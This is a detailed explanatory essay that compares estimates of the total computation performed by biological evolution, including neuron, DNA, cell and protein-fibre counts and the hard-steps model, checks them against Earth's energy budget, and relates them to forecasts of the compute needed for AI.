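Another way to estimate evolution's computation is to count the things in nature that seem to compute, estimate how many operations each performs per second, and multiply by time. This method avoids having to discount for wasted sunlight, but requires a definition of an operation. Published counts use such different definitions that their totals range from about 10^40 to 10^60 operations. The energy budget is a useful check on these counts. If one seems to require more power than the Earth receives, either the count is wrong or its operations use almost no energy.

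### Cotra's count of neurons

Cotra reasoned that nervous systems appeared around the time animals split from other organisms, about 600 million years ago. She rounded this span down from 1.9 × 10^16 seconds to 10^16, so her total is about half of what 600 million years implies.

Her typical animal is a nematode. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took the middle. The best-studied species, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she allowed each worm 10,000 FLOP/s. This is slightly more than one FLOP per second for each synapse, in line with Carlsmith's central figure for the human brain. The total is

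10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra uses nematodes to represent the whole animal kingdom because human brains add very little computation when averaged over hundreds of millions of years. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10^25 she assigns to nematodes. But billions of people have existed only very recently, while tiny animals have probably been about as numerous as they are now for most of the period.

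Cotra calls the worm an "average ancestor", which is a little misleading because a population of 10^21 is the size of a whole phylum, so her count includes side branches that did not lead to humans. Winfield guessed that our direct ancestors numbered between 1,000 and 100 million at a time.

Carlsmith's range for the human brain extends a hundredfold either side of his central figure, and the same uncertainty about worms would put Cotra's total anywhere from 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP. Her sum also leaves out everything between worms and people. A fruit fly has about 50 million synapses, nearly 7,000 times as many as *C. elegans*, so one fruit fly for every 7,000 nematodes would double the total.

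Cotra was more concerned about leaving out DNA and the cells from which neurons evolved. She thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, which was a reason to lower her estimate of what AI would need. She did not lower it, partly as a "fudge" to make up for these omissions.

### Checking the count against living worms

Cotra's total depends heavily on nematodes. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil contain 4.4 × 10^20 of them, give or take 15%. The researchers compiled 6,759 soil samples from every continent and used 73 maps of climate, soil and vegetation to estimate the numbers everywhere else.

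That is a little under half of Cotra's figure. The census leaves out deeper soil, leaf litter and the sea floor, and the usual methods of extracting worms from soil sometimes find fewer than half of them. So 10^21 is reasonable for today. It may be too high for the distant past, because van den Hoogen and colleagues found that nematodes are most abundant in soil rich in organic carbon. Such soil must have been rare before plants spread over the land, and worms in the sea would have had to make up the difference.

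The count also has to fit the energy available. At the human brain's efficiency of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, 10^25 FLOP/s takes 2 × 10^11 watts. That is about two millionths of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or 0.2% of the roughly 10^14 watts that life stores.

Real worms use more than this, because they also move, digest and grow. According to the census, soil nematodes breathe out about 110 million tonnes of carbon a month during the growing season. At 39,000 joules per gram of carbon, this is 1.6 × 10^12 watts, or 3.7 billionths of a watt per worm. A worm that performs 10^4 FLOP/s on that power performs 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, about a quarter of the figure for a whole human body. Cotra's figure therefore does not require worms to be implausibly efficient at computing. Worms probably use less power averaged over a year, because they are less active outside the growing season, but even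 at half the power their FLOP per joule would be within a factor of two of the human figure.

The same measurement counts against Ahuja and Schmidt's preferred ceiling of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. That ceiling allows animals with nervous systems less than 1/2,300 of the energy life has stored, but soil nematodes alone respire about 1.6% of what life stores today, about 37 times that share. At Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s per nematode, today's soil nematodes would exceed the ceiling in about 140 million years.

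### A count from the weight of animals

Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, reaches the same rate as Cotra from the mass of animals. Kurian, a physicist at Howard University, starts from the 2 billion tonnes of carbon in all the animals on Earth. He assumes that brains make up 1% of it and that one neuron contains a billionth of a gram of carbon, which gives 2 × 10^22 neurons. A neuron can fire at most about once a millisecond, so he counts 1,000 operations a second for each and rounds the total to 10^25 operations a second.

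The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Kurian counts the spikes that neurons could send at their maximum rate, while Cotra counts the arithmetic needed to reproduce what their synapses do. The two measures are fairly close for a human brain because a neuron fires far below its maximum rate, but each spike reaches thousands of synapses.

Kurian's method undercounts the neurons of nematode worms. An average soil nematode contains about 70 billionths of a gram of carbon, according to the census figures. By his rule, one per cent of that amounts to less than one neuron, but *C. elegans* has 302. If other species have about as many, soil nematodes have 1.3 × 10^23 neurons altogether, six times his total for all animals. Few of these neurons do as much computation as a human one, so the undercount affects the estimate of computation less than the neuron count.

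The Median Group, a research organisation, built a similar model from animal biomass, brain-to-body ratios and estimates of how much a brain computes. It was a rough check that took a couple of hours. The group concluded that no foreseeable computer could simulate evolution.

### Why the energy-based totals are higher

The total for all absorbed sunlight at the brain's efficiency, 2 × 10^47 FLOP, is two million times Cotra's. Three things account for the whole difference:

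| Reason for the difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| Life stores only about 10^14 of the 1.2 × 10^17 watts absorbed | 1,200 |
| Nervous systems would use only 0.2% of what life stores | 500 |
| Cotra's 10^16 seconds is shorter than a billion years | 3 |
| All three together | About 2 million |

The two methods give similar figures for how much an animal computes per joule, and differ mainly in the share of the energy they attribute to animals.

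Erdil's 10^45 FLOP is ten thousand times Cotra's figure. He excluded most of the unused sunlight but made no separate deduction for organisms without brains. The missing deduction and the difference in time period together account for a factor of about 1,600. The remaining factor of six comes from his rounder and slightly more generous allowances for energy and efficiency.

The energy budget also limits how much too low the neuron count could be. Even if animals had used all the energy life stores, and computed as efficiently as the brain, they could have performed only 500 times as many FLOP per second as Cotra assumed. Adding insects and fish could therefore raise her total a lot, but not to anywhere near 10^47.

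### Counting DNA

Counts of neurons leave out most of life, because plants, fungi and microbes have DNA but no neurons. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) suggest treating the living world as a parallel supercomputer. Its memory would be all the DNA on Earth, and its speed would be the rate at which cells copy DNA into RNA, the first step in using a gene.

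Landenmark and colleagues estimated the memory by multiplying the number of cells in each group of organisms by the size of a typical genome. The 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other cells without a nucleus, with 3.2 million bases each, hold 1.6 × 10^37 bases. Plants have far fewer cells but much larger genomes, and hold 3.6 × 10^37. The total is 5.3 × 10^37 bases, give or take about two thirds, and animals hold less than 1% of it. As a check, Landenmark and colleagues also made estimates from the concentration of DNA in soil and water, and from the share of DNA in living carbon. Both gave the same order of magnitude.

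The DNA count includes every copy, so a billion identical bacteria count as a billion genomes. The reason given is that each bacterium interacts separately with its surroundings. This makes sense for measuring activity, but a billion identical genomes do not contain a billion times as much information as one.

Landenmark and colleagues count each base copied into RNA as one operation. At about 30 bases a second, this gives the 10^39 operations a second that Scharf and Witkowski later used. Landenmark and colleagues call this the potential speed, since nobody knows how much of the world's DNA is being copied into RNA at any moment. In a well-fed culture of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, about a quarter of the genes are active, and the share in nature is probably much lower. In their abstract, they claim only that the real speed exceeds 10^24 operations a second, which is fifteen orders of magnitude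 below the potential speed.

The upper figure is too high even as a potential speed. Thirty bases a second is the speed of one RNA polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying, so applying it to every base assumes a separate polymerase for each, but a polymerase covers about 35 bases of DNA. If cells packed polymerases end to end along every strand on Earth, they would copy each base slightly less than once a second, for a total of about 5 × 10^37 bases a second.

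### Counting cells

Crockford and his colleagues estimated how many cells have ever lived by applying today's ratio of cells to primary production to production in the past. They estimated that about 10^30 cells are alive now and that between 10^39 and 10^40 have existed since life began. Microbes are so numerous that the size and cell count of larger organisms hardly affect the totals.

If the number of cells alive had always been 10^30, these totals would mean that cells lived for between a few months and four years on average. Some bacteria divide every half hour in the laboratory, but most microbes live where food is scarce and divide much less often.

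The figure of 10^40 cells is closer to a number of trials than a number of operations, since each new cell is a chance for natural selection to keep or discard a variant. Comparing it with 10^41 FLOP would therefore be a mistake. However, every new cell needs a copy of its genome, so the number of cells also gives a count of operations that is much more reliable than the potential speed of DNA. At 3.2 million bases per genome, life has copied between 3 × 10^45 and 3 × 10^46 bases.

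This count easily passes the energy test. Kempes and colleagues estimate that copying one base takes 12 molecules of ATP, or about 10^-18 joules. All the genome copying in the Earth's history would then have taken between 0.1% and 1% of the energy that life has stored. A base holds two bits, so at Erdil's 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the copying is equivalent to between 6 × 10^42 and 6 × 10^44 FLOP. That is more than Cotra's total for brains and less than Erdil's ceiling. It belongs in the comparison only if copying counts as computing. Nearly all of the copying also took place in microbes, in lineages that never evolved neurons.

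### Kurian's protein fibres

Kurian thinks that counts of neurons miss almost all of life's computation. He proposes that the missed computation happens in a type of protein fibre that gives cells their shape and internal scaffolding. These fibres occur in all eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi. They contain large, regular networks of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light.

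When many tryptophan molecules share the energy of one photon, they can release it much faster than a single molecule would, an effect called superradiance. Kurian's group measured the fraction of absorbed light that the fibres re-emit, and found signs of superradiance in water at room temperature. This was surprising because heat usually destroys such quantum states. Kurian concludes from calculations and laser measurements that a bundle of fibres could perform up to 10^13 operations a second.

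An operation here is a change from one quantum state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. A theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin limits how fast any physical system can make such changes:

changes per second ≤ 2E / (πħ)

E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. For one ultraviolet photon with an energy of 4.4 electronvolts, Kurian puts the limit at around 10^15 changes a second. The fibres would be within a factor of a hundred of this limit.

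He then adds up all the fibres on Earth. Eukaryotes contain 465 billion tonnes of carbon, and he assumes a billionth of a gram per cell and 100 fibres per cell, which gives almost 5 × 10^28 fibres. Each fibre performs up to 10^13 operations a second, so together they perform up to about 10^41, rounded down. He concludes that eukaryotic life can have performed no more than about 10^60 operations over the age of the Earth.

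Multiplying his inputs does not quite give that total. The Earth is 1.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so 10^41 operations a second gives 1.4 × 10^58 operations, or 7 × 10^58 without the rounding. His total for animal neurons, about 10^40 operations, is lower than his inputs imply, because his rate of 10^25 a second would produce about 10^42 over the same period.

The difference matters more for the fibres because he bases a conjecture on the total. Using the same theorem, he estimates that the observable universe could have performed 10^120 operations since it began. The square root of that is 10^60, which is also roughly the ratio of the age of the universe to the Planck time, the shortest interval with a clear meaning in physics. He takes this as a possible link between life and the cosmos. But the ratio is closer to 8 × 10^60, more than a hundred times what his inputs produce, so the match is loose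 enough to be a coincidence.

Plants make up 97% of the carbon in Kurian's estimate, and much of it is in wood, where most of the cells are dead. Land plants also appeared late in the Earth's history, so assuming today's biomass for the entire history adds roughly another factor of ten to the estimate. But Landenmark and colleagues use a much smaller plant cell, and their inputs imply about ten times as many eukaryotic cells as Kurian's do. These corrections matter much less than whether the fibres compute at all. Kurian's measurements show that the fibres can emit light collectively, but nobody in those experiments observed a cell using the light to process information.

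### What the energy budget rules out

If each operation in these counts erased one bit at the least energy physics allows, Kurian's 10^41 operations a second would take 2.9 × 10^20 watts, 2,300 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If each operation instead used up a new photon, they would take more than half a million times that sunlight. Ozone absorbs most ultraviolet light of the right wavelength before it reaches the ground, so the fibres would depend mainly on the very faint light that a cell's own chemistry gives off.

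The DNA count fails by less. Kurian himself puts the energy that RNA polymerase uses at about ten times kT per base, or 4 × 10^-20 joules, and the table uses that figure for the more realistic versions:

| Count | Operations per second | Joules per operation | Watts needed | Compared with absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (Cotra) | 10^25 | 2 × 10^-14 (human brain) | 2 × 10^11 | 2 millionths |
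| All DNA, potential speed | 10^39 | 2.9 × 10^-21 (Landauer limit) | 2.9 × 10^18 | 23 times |
| All DNA, potential speed | 10^39 | 4 × 10^-20 (RNA polymerase) | 4 × 10^19 | 340 times |
| All DNA, polymerases end to end | 5 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^-20 (RNA polymerase) | 2 × 10^18 | 17 times |
| Protein fibres (Kurian) | 10^41 | 2.9 × 10^-21 (Landauer limit) | 2.9 × 10^20 | 2,300 times |
| Protein fibres (Kurian) | 10^41 | 7 × 10^-19 (one photon) | 7 × 10^22 | 570,000 times |

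Using all sunlight as the energy budget is generous, since life stores less than a thousandth of it. With only the stored energy, cells could read just a tiny part of the world's DNA at any moment. Dividing all the energy that life has ever stored by the energy polymerase uses per base gives an upper limit of about 10^50 bases for the Earth's whole history.

None of this affects the size of the memory, because DNA that a cell is not reading needs little energy. Landenmark and colleagues' figure of 5.3 × 10^37 bases can be right even though most of those bases are idle.

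A stronger reply for Kurian is that his operations need not erase anything. The Landauer limit applies to energy that a system turns into heat, and it allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at 300 K. The Margolus–Levitin theorem applies to energy that a system contains, so a system that holds on to one joule can change state up to 6 × 10^33 times per second for as long as it lasts. If all the steps are reversible, the amount of sunlight received doesn't limit their number.

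Kurian argues that some of the fibres' steps are reversible. When a photon's energy spreads from one tryptophan molecule over the whole network, no information is lost, so there is no minimum amount of heat. But the result can affect the cell only if something registers it. Kurian accepts that registering the result is irreversible and generally leaves the fibres in a random mixture of states. He also expects organisms to need constant error correction, which erases bits.

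By his own figures, a human brain running its fibres at full speed would give off up to 100,000 watts in correcting errors. He compares this with the energy equivalent of the brain's mass, of which it would use 0.1% in 30 years, and regards a slightly lower rate as physically sustainable. But a brain cannot draw on that energy. It runs on about 20 watts from food, which is enough for full speed about one five-thousandth of the time.

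Kurian is also right that reversible copying is harder in practice than in theory. In 1973 Bennett used RNA polymerase as an example of a nearly reversible computer. Kurian objects that the real enzyme gives off heat at every step, even though the RNA matches the DNA letter for letter. The same objection applies to Kurian's fibres unless someone shows that they give off less heat.

10^60 is therefore only an upper limit on how many times the fibres could have changed state. Lifeless matter can produce numbers of that size too. In liquid water, each molecule breaks and remakes its bonds with its neighbours about once every trillionth of a second. Three tonnes of water therefore go through 10^41 such changes a second with no energy supply, which is as many as Kurian allows for all the plants, animals and fungi on Earth. His figure also doesn't support the 10^60 FLOP that one critic of Cotra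 proposed for an atom-by-atom simulation, since the two have only the exponent in common.

### The estimates side by side

The totals below are in several units, and only those in FLOP are directly comparable. Where an author gave a rate, the total assumes it stayed constant for the period shown.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Arithmetic to reproduce all nervous systems, with a nematode as the typical animal | 10^16 seconds, standing for 600 million to 1 billion years | 10^41 FLOP |
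| Shulman and Bostrom | Arithmetic to simulate all nervous systems | 1 billion years | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Kurian, neurons | Spikes of all animal neurons at top speed | Age of the Earth | 10^40 as published, 10^42 from his rate |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, whole body | Sunlight at the human body's efficiency, with an unexplained reduction | 1 billion years | 2 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | Sunlight at the brain's efficiency, with an unexplained reduction | 1 billion years | 6 × 10^40 FLOP |
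| Erdil | Sunlight at the Landauer limit, after discounts | 1 billion years | 10^45 FLOP |
| Brain efficiency, life's energy | All energy stored by life | Since life began | 2 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Brain efficiency, sunlight | All absorbed sunlight | 1 billion years | 2 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Landauer limit, sunlight | Most bits that absorbed sunlight could erase | 1 billion years | 1.4 × 10^54 erasures |
| Kempes and colleagues | Amino acids that bacteria add to proteins | 1 billion years | At least 6 × 10^46 amino acids |
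| Crockford | Cells that have ever lived | Since life began | 10^39 to 10^40 cells |
| Genome copying | One genome for each of those cells | Since life began | 3 × 10^45 to 3 × 10^46 bases |
| Landenmark and colleagues | Bases copied into RNA if cells read all DNA at once | 1 billion years | 3 × 10^55 bases |
| DNA reading, limited by energy | Bases copied into RNA using all energy stored by life | Since life began | 10^50 bases |
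| Kurian, protein fibres | Most changes of quantum state in eukaryotes | Age of the Earth | 10^60 as published, 10^58 to 10^59 from his inputs |

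## Whether the same computation would be enough to repeat evolution

A computer that could perform as many operations as evolution did might still not produce intelligence by running evolution again. It would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their brains, and a single run might fail if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. But a programmer could avoid much of natural selection's waste, so a rerun might need either more or less computation than the original.

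### Computing the animals' surroundings

Simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself uses, as in the falling water example, so the energy the Earth has received might not be enough to simulate human evolution.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a related objection in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), which is that Cotra's neuron count leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world around the animals. He points out that what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a program cannot compute the neurons without also computing the world. He gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose training requires keeping track of the board as well as running the neural network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a forest might take a great deal.

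Sempere did not know how large the error was. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post, suggested judging it by how much the environment adds to the computation. An extra 10% would be within the estimate's precision, a total ten times larger would make the estimate a mistake, and a total 10^10 times larger would make it a disaster.

Sempere gave two reference points, the video game Minecraft and a model of the atmosphere. The computer that Minecraft's makers recommend can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied this by Cotra's 10^16 seconds and got 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For the atmosphere, they used a Japanese supercomputer with a peak of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which gives 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both totals are more than a hundred billion times smaller than Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP, so adding them barely changes it.

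The atmospheric figure is too high for that model, because the supercomputer ran faster than real time. It simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10^16 FLOP. A billion years of such days would take 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the figure in Ahuja and Schmidt's table. They do note that the true requirement would be lower.

A more serious problem is that both figures cover only one machine. A copy of Minecraft computes the landscape near one player, while Cotra's world contains 10^21 worms. Using as much computation for the surroundings as she allows for the neurons, 10^25 FLOP/s, would double her total and provide one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. About 50 million worms would have to share each computer. If every worm had its own, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, which is more than Erdil's 10^45. That is 21 orders of magnitude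 more than if all the worms shared one copy of the game.

### One operation per atom

A much larger figure comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. The post objects to counting only neurons. During an animal's life, activity in the brain changes the brain, so it makes sense to compare that activity with the training of an AI model. What changes during evolution is DNA. An animal's thoughts affect its descendants' DNA only by helping or harming its chances of reproducing, and the same is true of its heartbeat, its digestion and the weather. The post concludes that an upper bound has to include all of these, down to the level of molecules:

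10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds × 1 operation per atom per second = 10^60 operations

The post itself gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, but its factors multiply to 10^44 and 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt use the corrected total.

Most of the factors are arbitrary. There were no people for nearly all of the billion years, so the ten billion people are only a unit of mass. The post does not explain the factor of a million, which brings the total to 10^44 atoms. That is about half the number in the atmosphere and less than a thousandth of the number in the oceans.

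One operation per atom per second is also far too few, as the post acknowledges. Atoms in a molecule vibrate so fast that programs usually simulate them in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. A single operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75, and each step takes many operations because every atom pushes and pulls on its neighbours. So 10^60 is not an upper bound on the computation needed to simulate the Earth atom by atom, but it is still ten million times more than the 10^53 FLOP that a billion years of absorbed sunlight could power at ten bit erasures per FLOP. That sunlight could not power an ordinary digital simulation of even a small part of the Earth in this much detail.

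### Whether a simpler world would do

Selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings, as Meandering Moose says, but that doesn't mean a rerun of evolution has to simulate every atom. Selection depends on which animals survive and how many offspring they have. A much simpler program would be enough if it favoured roughly the same brains.

Shulman and Bostrom think a program could plausibly test an animal's abilities with far fewer operations than simulating its brain over a natural lifetime would take. AI programs already learn in very abstract surroundings, such as simple games and collections of mathematical problems. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. A programmer could reward abstract reasoning directly, whereas natural selection often rewarded quick reflexes.

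Nobody knows how simple a world could be and still might produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to describe the least detailed such world, and gave up. They considered including only as much detail as human senses can detect, but this would leave out microbes, which strongly influenced human evolution. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and organisms, and therefore fewer mutations. A sealed dome would still depend on the climate outside it. Skipping the periods when little happened would save computation, but might leave out something important.

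They also noticed that a simplified world defeats the purpose of the estimate. Evolution's total is appealing because that much computation produced intelligence at least once. The total for a simplified world depends on someone's guess about which parts of the Earth's history mattered.

### The space of possible brains

A programmer also has to decide which brains the search can try. Jennifer Lin raised this problem in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (April 2022), a prize-winning review of Cotra's forecast. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she thinks rerunning evolution would take at least three things that Cotra's estimate leaves out: a complex environment, a space of brain designs to search, and simulated bodies that connect the brains to the environment. Lin expects virtual reality to make the environment technically possible but says, without giving a figure, that it might take up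 a significant share of the computation.

More computing power cannot make up for a badly chosen space of designs, because a search can only find brains that its programmer lets it describe. Lin points out that real brains have more complicated connections than the AI models of 2020, with signals running both forwards and backwards, and that their structure changes during life. If one of these features is essential and the programmer leaves it out, the search will never succeed, but including everything may make the space too large to search.

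Lin suggests getting an upper bound by supposing that the computer tries every design in the space. Evolution didn't search this way. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Even if all 10^40 had been different, they could have tried every possible sequence of only about 66 DNA letters. Evolution found brains without an exhaustive search because small changes to a working animal often produce another working animal. To repeat this on a computer, a programmer would need a way of describing brains that has the same property.

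It is hard to estimate the chance that the brain has some crucial structure that such a search would miss. A commenter on Lin's review thought the disagreement was a matter of intuition. By the commenter's account, Lin put the chance at around 50% and Cotra put it at 10%, while the commenter considered even 5% generous.

### Whether the Earth was lucky

Even an exact copy of the early Earth might not produce intelligence a second time. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities: that there is a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, which evolution follows on most planets with life, or that intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence does not tell us which possibility is true. The same problem applies to the origin of life. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support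 System* (2026) cites an analysis by David Spiegel and Edwin Turner showing that life's early appearance on Earth is compatible both with life being nearly certain to arise and with the odds being astronomically small.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You are one of the people created. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist, so heads and tails start out equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence that there are many people, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads.

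The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more observers. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the odds are 10^1000 to 1 in favour of this view, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. They acknowledge that some people will object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Erdil does not consider the assumption justifiable.

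The selection effect does not distort evidence from abilities that evolved outside our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since independently evolved good memories and the use of tools. Our ancestors must have evolved the abilities that led to us, however unlikely that was, but our existence did not require octopuses to become clever. Evolving an animal about as clever as an octopus from that ancestor therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck.

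This evidence covers only part of the path to human intelligence. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists the possibilities that remain. Human intelligence may also evolve easily, or it may be a difficult step beyond chimpanzees, crows and octopuses. The worm's nervous system may have been a lucky design, unusually easy to extend.

### How much computation luck could add

Erdil first suggested dividing the total by the chance that one planet succeeds. If that chance is 1 in 10^20, his ceiling rises from 10^45 to 10^65 FLOP. A commenter on his LessWrong post, whom Ahuja and Schmidt identify as the AI researcher John Schulman, replied that many separate attempts achieve much less than one long attempt with the same total computation.

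One long attempt can take less total time than many short ones because it can keep building on its own progress. Suppose intelligence requires two discoveries in sequence, each taking 100 billion years on average. A planet that is habitable for five billion years has about 1 chance in 830 of making both. One success would therefore take an average of 830 such planets, or about 4,100 billion years of evolution in total. A single planet that stayed habitable would take 200 billion years on average.

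The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the general version of this model in 1983. A "hard step" is a necessary development that would take much longer, on average, than the time a planet stays habitable. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use the model to estimate how common advanced civilisations are. If intelligence needs N hard steps, with average waiting times a₁ to a_N, the chance of completing them all in time T is about

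T^N / (N! × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_N)

Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance by 2^N. Researchers use the same formula for cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell.

Erdil took the odds from Hanson's work, which implies that civilisations that expand through space start roughly a billion light-years apart. He estimated that a region of that size contains 10^20 planets, so a planet has about 1 chance in 10^20 of producing such a civilisation in ten billion years. Raising this to roughly even odds takes a factor of 10^20, and since the chance grows as T^N,

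time needed ÷ time available = 10^(20/N)

If a rerun uses as much computation per simulated year as the original, its total grows by the same factor:

| Hard steps | Increase in time and computation | Cotra's 10^41 FLOP becomes | Erdil's 10^45 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 | 10^65 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 | 10^55 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 | 5 × 10^51 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 | 2 × 10^48 |
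| 10 | 100 | 10^43 | 10^47 |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 | 5 × 10^46 |

Erdil used ten steps and called the resulting factor of 100 "relatively insignificant", but Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate, with a range of three to twelve. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the correction as at most six orders of magnitude, which is slightly less than the formula gives for three steps.

Estimates of N, the number of hard steps, come from the timing of events on Earth. Hanson gives the example of someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about the successes. In a successful attempt, a lock that would take a million years on average typically takes about as long as one that would take ten hours, because both must open within the hour. The time left over at the end has the same average length as the time spent on each hard lock. If the Earth is habitable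 for 5.4 billion years, the average gap is therefore 5.4 billion years divided by N + 1. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests roughly four hard steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen.

Estimates based on two gaps are bound to be rough. Carter first proposed one or two steps, partly because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for about five billion more years. He later reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007).

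The formula 20/N also assumes that all the steps are about equally hard. With ten equal steps and odds of 1 in 10^20, a more exact calculation gives a factor of about 200 instead of 100. But if nine of the steps each take ten times the available time on average and the tenth accounts for the rest of the improbability, reaching even odds would take about 20,000 times the available time. The hardest step causes almost all of that delay. The lock example shows why we cannot learn from the Earth's history which case we are in. Erdil's correction is therefore close to the smallest that the odds and number of steps allow.

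The odds that the same computation would repeat evolution are also uncertain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes a best-fitting world with five hard steps that take 75 billion years each on average, or 375 billion years in total. That is about 80 times the age of the Earth. Multiplying Erdil's ceiling by 80 to correct for this would raise it to about 10^47 FLOP.

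A programmer might also avoid some of the delay by running many worlds at once and, whenever one completed a hard step, copying it to all the other machines. Real planets cannot share progress like this. However, the programmer would have to recognise the step when it happened, and an early nervous system might not look promising.

There may have been no hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers other reasons why some developments seem to have happened only once. The first species to succeed may have crowded out later ones, or other successful lines may have died out without leaving a trace. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic parts from bacteria more than a billion years ago. The amoeba *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago, but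 only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If those species had died out long ago, biologists would probably think that only the ancestors of plants and algae had done this.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. If they are right, the estimate for a rerun needs no correction for luck, and a programmer could save time by starting the simulation with plenty of oxygen.

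### From apes to humans

Erdil also considered an argument that could remove the correction entirely. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, but our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six million years ago. With six hard steps in 5.4 billion years, the chance that a particular gap is shorter than six million years is about 0.7%. So if most of what makes general intelligence possible appeared in the last few million years, evolution probably did not need extraordinary luck to produce it. Erdil remained unsure about this.

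The argument assumes that the step to human intelligence first became possible with the apes. The length of a hard step is the wait between when it first becomes possible and when it happens. If only apes could have taken this step, the wait was short and the argument works. But if earlier monkeys, elephants or crows could also have taken it, the wait may have lasted tens or hundreds of millions of years, even if the change itself was quick.

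If only easy steps separate the last hard step from people who can ask about it, we should even expect that hard step to be recent. So Shulman and Bostrom conclude only that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. A single hard step in that time would be enough to make the correction necessary again.

Biologists and physicists disagree about whether that one step exists. Mills and colleagues found human origins in every list of hard steps they surveyed, but they doubt that humans belong there. Other animals have most of the separate abilities that human technology depends on, and other human species such as Neanderthals may have been close to us in intelligence before they died out. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution had two exceptionally difficult steps, the genetic code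 and symbolic language. In both cases, a code and whatever reads it are useless without each other, so they have to develop together. The paper supports this conjecture with a mathematical model but doesn't estimate the odds.

With only two hard steps, Erdil's formula would add ten orders of magnitude. But engineers who want an intelligent machine do not need to evolve the genetic code, and they can train it on language people have already written. Luck in evolution increases the computation they need only if it affected a step they have to repeat.

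### How wasteful natural selection is

Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it can benefit from what it learns. Much selection acts on other traits, such as immune defenses and the ways parasites evade them, which keep evolving in response to each other. The same lethal mutations also keep appearing, because evolution keeps no record of which ones have already failed.

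Even useful changes spread slowly. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a formula for the average time a successful gene takes to reach a whole population:

generations = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the size of the population and s is the gene's advantage. In a population of 100,000, a gene that gives its bearers 3% more children takes 768 generations to spread through the population. A programmer who noticed the gene could copy it into every simulated animal in one generation. This would remove a long delay, but it would not make the whole search 768 times faster, because many genes can spread at once.

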